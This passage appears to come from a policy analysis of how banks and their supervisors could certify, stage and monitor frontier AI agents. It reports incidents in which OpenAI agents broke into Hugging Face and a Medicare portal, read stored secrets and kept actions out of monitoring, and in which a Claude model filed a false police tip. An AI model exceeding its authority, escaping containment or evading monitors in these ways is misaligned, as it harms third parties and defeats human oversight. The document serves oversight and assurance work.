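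California added two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organizations can assess AI models and systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the law's framework voluntary. A verifier might report that a developer complies with SB 53, but because SB 53 sets no limit on risk, a bank could not learn from that report how likely its payments are to stop.

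SB 813 was originally much closer to certification. The first version, analyzed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have given civil immunity for harm caused by a model if a private body designated by the state's attorney general had certified the model. A later version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to write minimum standards and stricter advanced ones.

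Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek certificates, and a reason to seek them from the most lenient certifier. It would also have moved the cost of a wrong certificate onto other people. If a certified model halted a bank's payments and caused $100 million in losses, the bank might have had no claim against the developer. The legislature was right to be wary of giving immunity before anyone had shown that the certificates would be accurate.

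Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. OpenAI wants states to align on core elements that include such audits, published safety frameworks and incident reports. None of these state laws certifies a model as safe for a sector.

States can also act after harm. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. A court could impose stricter conditions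 than any of the voluntary schemes, and the case may bring out internal records that banks wouldn't otherwise see. But a bank can't wait for a judgment each time it chooses a model.

### Europe can withdraw a model but does not approve it

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers over general-purpose models. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, request access to the source code, and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk across the EU, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

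The developer of a very capable model has to notify the Commission and manage the risks, but it does not need approval before releasing the model. Withdrawal works only if the developer has not published the weights. The act's test is large-scale harm, so an agent that might stop one bank's payments for a day would probably not meet it.

For uses that the act classes as high-risk, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements. This is the nearest thing in European AI law to a certificate for a stated use. For most of these uses, including judging a person's creditworthiness, the provider carries out the check itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems. A CE mark on a lender's creditworthiness system therefore usually means that the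 supplier has vouched for its own product. The supplier of a flaw-finding agent would not have to complete the assessment, because that use is not on the high-risk list.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi describe what each will do.

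| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | It can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
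| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that their access covers only agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not because it is unfavorable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

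Critics soon objected that the assessors work under conditions few employees face. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and said that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

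The agreements fall well short of Altman's promise, but they have some value. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found flaws including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's own staff had apparently missed this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the cuts. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

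Restricted access weakens a finding of no misbehavior much more than a finding of misbehavior. Suppose a developer has done 50 training runs, and models misbehaved in five of them. An assessor who examines five runs chosen at random has a 58 percent chance of missing all the bad ones. If the developer chooses the runs, that chance could be as high as 100 percent. OpenAI gave METR its largest run, which is a reasonable place to look for trouble, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. But a bank should read "no misbehavior found" as applying only to that run.

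Time is another constraint. METR and Redwood researchers had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A certifier with dozens of models to examine would face the same problem every month.

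thezvi notes that none of the four agreements has an assessor check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce hopes to study how test results affect release decisions in early 2027, which would come closer to such a check. An assessor can always decline to give an opinion. Apollo Research did so for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, according to its *Scheming research*, and Anthropic released the model anyway. Banks could give such a refusal some force by agreeing not to use a model until a named assessor has reached a conclusion about it.

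### Private certificates and insurers

Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 that sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, such as assigning responsibility and assessing risks. An accredited auditor checks the organization and can refuse the certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, more than a year before Mythos Preview existed. The auditor could not have considered what that model would do, so a bank should treat the certificate as evidence about Anthropic's procedures.

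The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and links certification to insurance. Because AIUC-1 applies to agents, it comes closer than ISO 42001 to covering the configuration a bank approves. An insurer also loses money if an agent it approved later causes damage, so it has more reason to be careful than an auditor who is paid either way.

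An insurer's financial interest in an agent's safety stops at the limit of the policy. If an agent could cost a bank and its customers $100 million and the policy pays at most $20 million, the insurer has no financial reason to worry about the other $80 million. An insurer that covers 30 banks that use the same agent might well refuse to insure against a failure that affects all 30, which is the failure that most concerns a supervisor.

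### The lesson of credit ratings

Banks and their supervisors have relied on privately paid certifiers before. A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Since about 1970, the main agencies have mostly charged the companies that issue debt, not the investors who use the ratings. In the years before 2008, banks packaged thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. An issuer unhappy with one agency's rating could try another agency.

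The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. Regulators had made these rating errors more dangerous by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, which left banks with less to absorb losses when the ratings were wrong.

Besides the conflict of interest, the ratings failed because the agencies' models greatly underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell across the country. A bank can similarly underestimate how often an agent and its barrier fail together. Companies also pay for ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings held up much better. Mortgage securities were newer and more complicated, with a short record and a few large issuers that brought the agencies repeat business. Frontier models share all these features.

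Shopping for certifiers can get an unsafe agent certified even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each of three assessors has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe agent. If the developer can hire all three and publish only the best result, the agent has a 49 percent chance of getting a pass. If a supervisor requires all three to pass it, the chance drops to 0.8 percent. A developer can also shop for a favorable result if it can set the assessors' scope or edit their reports.

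There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors makes their reports more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Banks might gain less from the same change, because an AI model's behavior is harder to recheck than pollution, but they could afford it. If assessing an agent cost $3 million and 30 banks split the bill equally, each would pay $100,000.

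### An industry body, a drug-style regulator, or no license

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. OpenAI also says it will work with other frontier developers on standards, with or without government support. Developers know best how their models fail, and they can update a test faster than a legislature can amend a law. Aviation offers a precedent, since an industry group wrote its software standard, DO-178C. But manufacturers can't certify an aircraft by declaring that they followed the standard, because the FAA has to accept the result. Even with that power, the FAA delegated too much of the checking to Boeing. An AI standards body without a regulator behind it would face less oversight than Boeing did.

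Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern neural networks, favors an approval process like the one for drugs, in which the developer has to show that a model is safe before releasing it. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the most information and money, and unlike every American scheme described here, it allows a model to be refused. It also shares the FDA's difficulty with general-purpose AI, because a frontier model, unlike a drug, has no stated use.

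Delay is a more practical problem. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in about ten months. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind frontier models on AISI's cyber tests, so if certification took as long as a drug review, criminals might have an equivalent model before banks were allowed to use the original. A regulator could avoid this by letting selected defenders use the model during the review, but would then need fair, public criteria for selecting them, which the American framework lacks.

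Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, opposes licensing. People who share his view worry that officials would use licenses to punish companies they dislike, and that large developers would use a complicated process to keep out small ones. Londoño's warning about trusted partners reflects the same fear, and Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department makes it plausible. But the 19-day shutdown happened in a country without a licensing law. Since officials can already block a model at their discretion, a license with a published criterion, a deadline and a right of appeal could leave developers less exposed to political pressure.

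Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would get some protection from lawsuits when customers misuse their models. The proposal is close to the first version of SB 813 and has the same weakness. If certifiers compete for developers' business, the government has to notice when one becomes too lenient, which financial regulators failed to do with the rating agencies.

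For banks, the best candidate is probably a supervisor that hires outside assessors. The supervisor already has the power to make a bank stop, and it knows what a day without payments would cost. It lacks the technical skill to assess a model and the right to examine the developer's. It could buy the skill with a levy on banks, and choose the assessors itself so that neither the bank nor the developer could pick a lenient one. Access would be harder to get, because a developer in California can turn down a request from a supervisor in Frankfurt or London. But developers that refused would lose valuable customers if the supervisors of the largest banks all declined to approve agents built on models their assessors could not examine.

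## Keeping an approval valid after release

Suppose a supervisor's assessors have accepted the bank's safety case and the flaw-finding agent has started work. The case describes the agent, its surroundings and its attackers as they were during testing, and any of these could change within a week. The bank therefore needs rules for when to reopen the approval and records that show whether the case's assumptions still hold.

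### Changes that reopen an approval

| Change | Example | What the bank should retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model | All agent and barrier tests, counting clean runs from zero |
| New tool or permission | The agent gets a web browser | The barriers around the new route, then agent runs on tasks that use the tool |
| Weakened safeguard | The supplier loosens a filter | Agent and barrier tests with the weaker safeguard, while the agent stays off |
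| New threat | Criminals get an equivalent model | New ways of misleading the agent, recovery drills and the estimate of benefit |
| Incident elsewhere | The same model attacks another company | The same situation re-created in the bank's configuration, plus a search of past logs |

Brinsa suggests scaling each check to the size of the change. A narrow change might need only a targeted check, while a large increase in autonomy would need an independent assessment under criteria published in advance. He would also reopen an approval if someone discovered that a supposedly contained agent could reach the internet, even if the model had not changed. Such a discovery can be worse than an announced change because it also casts doubt on earlier test results.

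A change to the software around a model can matter as much as a change to the model. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's public software and standing instructions, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. A bank that builds its own agent on the same model can't assume the same reduction. If the bank lost a safeguard that strong, an agent that had tried to leave its scope once in 1,000 runs might try once in ten.

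Removing a tool can also create risks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were meant to use were missing or broken. A bank that needs to remove a tool for safety reasons should do so immediately and also withdraw the tasks that depend on that tool.

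If every small edit required a full retest, staff would put off useful repairs. The 3,000 runs take five days on 100 copies of the agent, so a bank that edited its prompt twice a month would spend 120 days a year testing. Like a device maker with a change control plan, the bank could agree in advance with its supervisor that minor edits need only 300 runs, including every task the agent has failed before. These runs take 12 hours but can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100, so the bank would have to rely on its daily records to catch a smaller decline.

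Incidents elsewhere could also trigger frequent reviews of an approval. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Ziosi expects such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. A bank could limit full investigations to incidents that involve its own model, a similar tool or a similar kind of task. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release, experience with other models and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. A bank's contract could require the company to report any reassessment that affects the model the bank uses.

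### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a few users get access first and others follow. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra with tighter protections against harmful cyber actions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI would give stronger cyber access first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through its Daybreak program.

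*California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that OpenAI later gave some Daybreak customers access to a model called GPT-6 Cyber, after the model had found 81 new flaws in Firefox. That count shows that wider access could be useful to defenders. Judging whether wider access is safe also requires counting how often the model exceeded its authority, and deciding beforehand how many such cases would still permit the next stage of release.

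A bank whose agent will eventually do 10,000 tasks a year, or about 27 a day, could use these two stages:

| Stage | Tasks per day | Review | Clean tasks needed, in total | 95% upper limit on attempts to leave scope | Shortest duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | A person checks every log the same day | 300 | 1 in 100 | 60 days |
| 2 | 27 | Automatic monitoring, with a person checking a sample | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 more days |

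The bank can add the two counts only if the agent has the same configuration and similar tasks in both stages, and if monitoring in stage 2 would still catch an attempt. If the agent gets a new permission for stage 2, the count starts again. The bank should therefore give the agent more work before it widens the agent's access.

This rule will often hold back a good agent. An agent that tries to leave its scope once in 3,000 tasks on average does so at a third of the limit, but has only a 37 percent chance of completing 3,000 tasks without an attempt. If the bank plans on 4,750 tasks from the start and allows one such attempt, the chance of passing rises to 53 percent, but the stage takes about 65 days longer. If the agent gets into another system, the bank should stop the stage regardless of the count.

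Supervisors could also stagger adoption across banks. If three of the 30 banks start several months before the others, a fault that appears in ordinary work during those months will affect three banks instead of 30. But an attacker who finds a weakness early can still wait to exploit it until the other banks have adopted the model.

### The Hugging Face breach

Two incidents involving agents at OpenAI came to light only after the agents had acted outside the company. The incidents are evidence of how long even a developer with great technical skill can take to notice a problem. A bank can't use them to estimate its own agent's failure rate, because both involved internal models without the usual safeguards of public products.

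In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 700 agents took part, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives most of this chronology:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
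| May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the run continue |
| 4 July | An internal service that the agents have compromised fails, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | The main attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
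| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An internal tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face had therefore announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew it was the attacker. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes the stronger allegation, untested in court, that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

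The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but the people who received its alert decided that the test could continue. An on-call engineer may see many harmless alerts, so the decision may have been harder than it looks in hindsight. A bank can make such decisions easier by treating unexplained activity outside the agent's scope as a reason to suspend the approval. The agent would then stay off until someone found the cause, even if the work was urgent.

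### The Medicare portal

In the second incident, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent was first refused certain information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

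Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

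Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice after the discovery. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was necessary, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

For a bank, the type of task is as worrying as the delay. A bank might test its flaw-finding agent thoroughly and give much less attention to a research assistant built on the same model. The Medicare case suggests that an assistant with internet access also needs tests in which a website refuses its requests.

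### Measuring the delay

Detection delay is the time between an unauthorized action and the moment someone responsible recognizes it. Notification delay is the time from then until the affected organization hears about it.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized action begins | 8 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI recognizes it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Detection delay | 12 days | Up to 54 days |
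| OpenAI reports it | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Notification delay | Up to 1 day | At least 29 days |

At 27 tasks a day, a bank's agent would complete about 320 tasks in 12 days and nearly 1,500 in 54. If the bank can take 54 days to discover a failure, it doesn't yet know whether the agent's last 54 days of work were free of failures, so it would have to wait 54 days after the 3,000th task before moving on from stage 2.

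Known delays give too favorable a picture because they leave out incidents nobody has found. In September, outside researchers reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

A bank can measure its own delay with drills. A test team imitates an unauthorized action at a random hour, without warning the people who monitor the agent, and times the response. If the monitors catch all 20 imitated actions within 30 minutes, the bank can be 95 percent confident that they would catch at least 86 percent of similar actions that quickly. Raising the 86 percent to 99 percent would take about 300 drills without a miss. The result applies only to the kinds of misbehavior that the test team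 thinks to imitate.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its systems detecting a problem, and that work will pause automatically if the problem is unresolved. That target would not have shortened the Medicare delay, because OpenAI found the break-in only by reviewing old records. It also does not define when staff may call a problem resolved. A bank should measure response time from the unauthorized action until the agent has stopped.

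### When developers pause or withdraw

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or reach the internet. It then assessed each workload before restarting it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In August it also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards.

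The new controls add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for some parts of training, according to Fortune (2026). Experts told Fortune that computing for the investigation probably cost $4 million to $15 million. These costs give a developer a reason to restart early, so a bank should look for evidence of both the pause and a fix.

OpenAI provided some evidence of this kind during its September pause, which began after a research model got onto the internet. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. The retest was sensible because it addressed the failure that had caused the pause. The Straits Times reports that the exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

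In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

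OpenAI deserves credit for holding back a model while customers were waiting for it. But the replacement arrived about seven weeks after its predecessor failed on the behavior that matters most for a bank's agent. A bank should ask for both models' results on the same tests. It should also ask how many versions OpenAI tried in between, because a developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes may end up with one that performs better on the test than in actual work.

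The 19-day government shutdown of Anthropic's models is a better guide to what a bank might face than OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody outside OpenAI depended on Astra, so no customer lost a working service.

### What the bank has to maintain

Version pinning, which keeps the agent on one exact model version, prevents silent upgrades if the supplier honors the contract. But the published evidence about that version can still change. Within 26 days of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had corrected results in the system card, the model's published safety document, because a health test had been misconfigured. It had also updated some alignment tests and added a section on always-on agents powered by Astra. A bank that cites a system card in its safety case should check it regularly for corrections.

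The bank's logs and off switch must be out of the agent's reach. Axios reports that on 19 July, OpenAI's agents broke into some of the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. If a bank's agent could do the same, the bank might no longer be able to trust its logs.

The logs should also record near misses, which are unauthorized actions that did no harm because a safeguard or luck prevented it. Brinsa describes one in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, told to perform example tasks on random web pages, sent a false report about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police tip line. A spam filter kept the report from investigators. The model's instructions prohibited logins and purchases, among other things, but did not mention submitting forms. A log that recorded only harm would have missed the incident, and the gap in the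 instructions would have remained.

Near misses are most useful when banks share them. If an agent makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 30,000 tasks and each bank runs 10,000 tasks a year, one bank will see the mistake about once in three years, but 30 banks together will see it about ten times a year. Laws on incident reporting mostly concern serious incidents, so a bank supervisor would need to collect near misses itself. Suppliers should contribute too. In September, OpenAI published a disclosure framework in which it promised to favor transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The bank should also give its supplier a contact who is available day and night, so that a warning doesn't wait in a general inbox as one did in Australia.

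Any security engineer on duty should be able to switch the agent off without asking permission. In the earlier example, the agent saves the bank an expected $4 million a year, or about $11,000 a day, so a two-day pause costs about $22,000. An average serious incident costs $10.5 million. The pause is worthwhile if its chance of preventing such an incident is greater than about 1 in 480. Restarting should require approval from someone who is not under pressure to finish the work.

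By the same calculation, losing the flaw-finding agent for 19 days would cost about $210,000, which a large bank can easily bear. Losing a model that does daily work could cost far more. Suppose the model reviews 20,000 suspicious payments a day and the remaining staff can review only 4,000. After 19 days, 304,000 payments would be awaiting review, unless the bank let them through unchecked.

Shorter interruptions can happen without any safety concern. On 2 October 2025, a permissions mistake at OpenAI cut off agent and coding features for some users at business customers. Most of them lost access for more than two hours, and full recovery took more than six (OpenAI, 2025). A bank can test its fallback by switching off the supplier's model for a day and having staff do the work without it.

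### Models change faster than assessors can finish

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July, and Mythos 5.1 came out in September. Detailed assessments can take longer than these gaps:

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| 3,000 test runs at the bank, with 100 copies of the agent | 5 days |
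| METR and Redwood's study of one week of activity around the Hugging Face attack | At least 4 weeks |
| AISI's investigation of the attack in its July test, from discovery to publication | 87 days |
| Apollo Research's planned assessment inside OpenAI | 4 months |
| AISI's construction of the Zero Energy test | 5 months |

A four-month assessment that began on the day GPT-6 Astra came out would end in early January, nearly seven weeks after GPT-6.2 became OpenAI's newest Astra model. AISI published its investigation of Mythos 5 in October, when Mythos 5.1 was already available.

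Tests are much quicker to run than to build. AISI published Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the model's release because the simulated network already existed. A bank can also save time by keeping its test machines, tasks and drills ready for the next model. It will still have to add harder tests as the old ones become too easy for newer models.

The bank also does not need every new model. If it keeps one version for six months and spends the last month testing a replacement, it can always have an approved agent running, provided the supplier keeps the old version available. A newer model does not make the old one more likely to leave its scope, but attackers may use the newer one. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows about 2.4-fold in six months. The bank can keep relying on its evidence about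 the agent's behavior as long as the configuration and the work stay the same, but it needs to retest the barriers against outside attack and update its estimate of the threat every few months.
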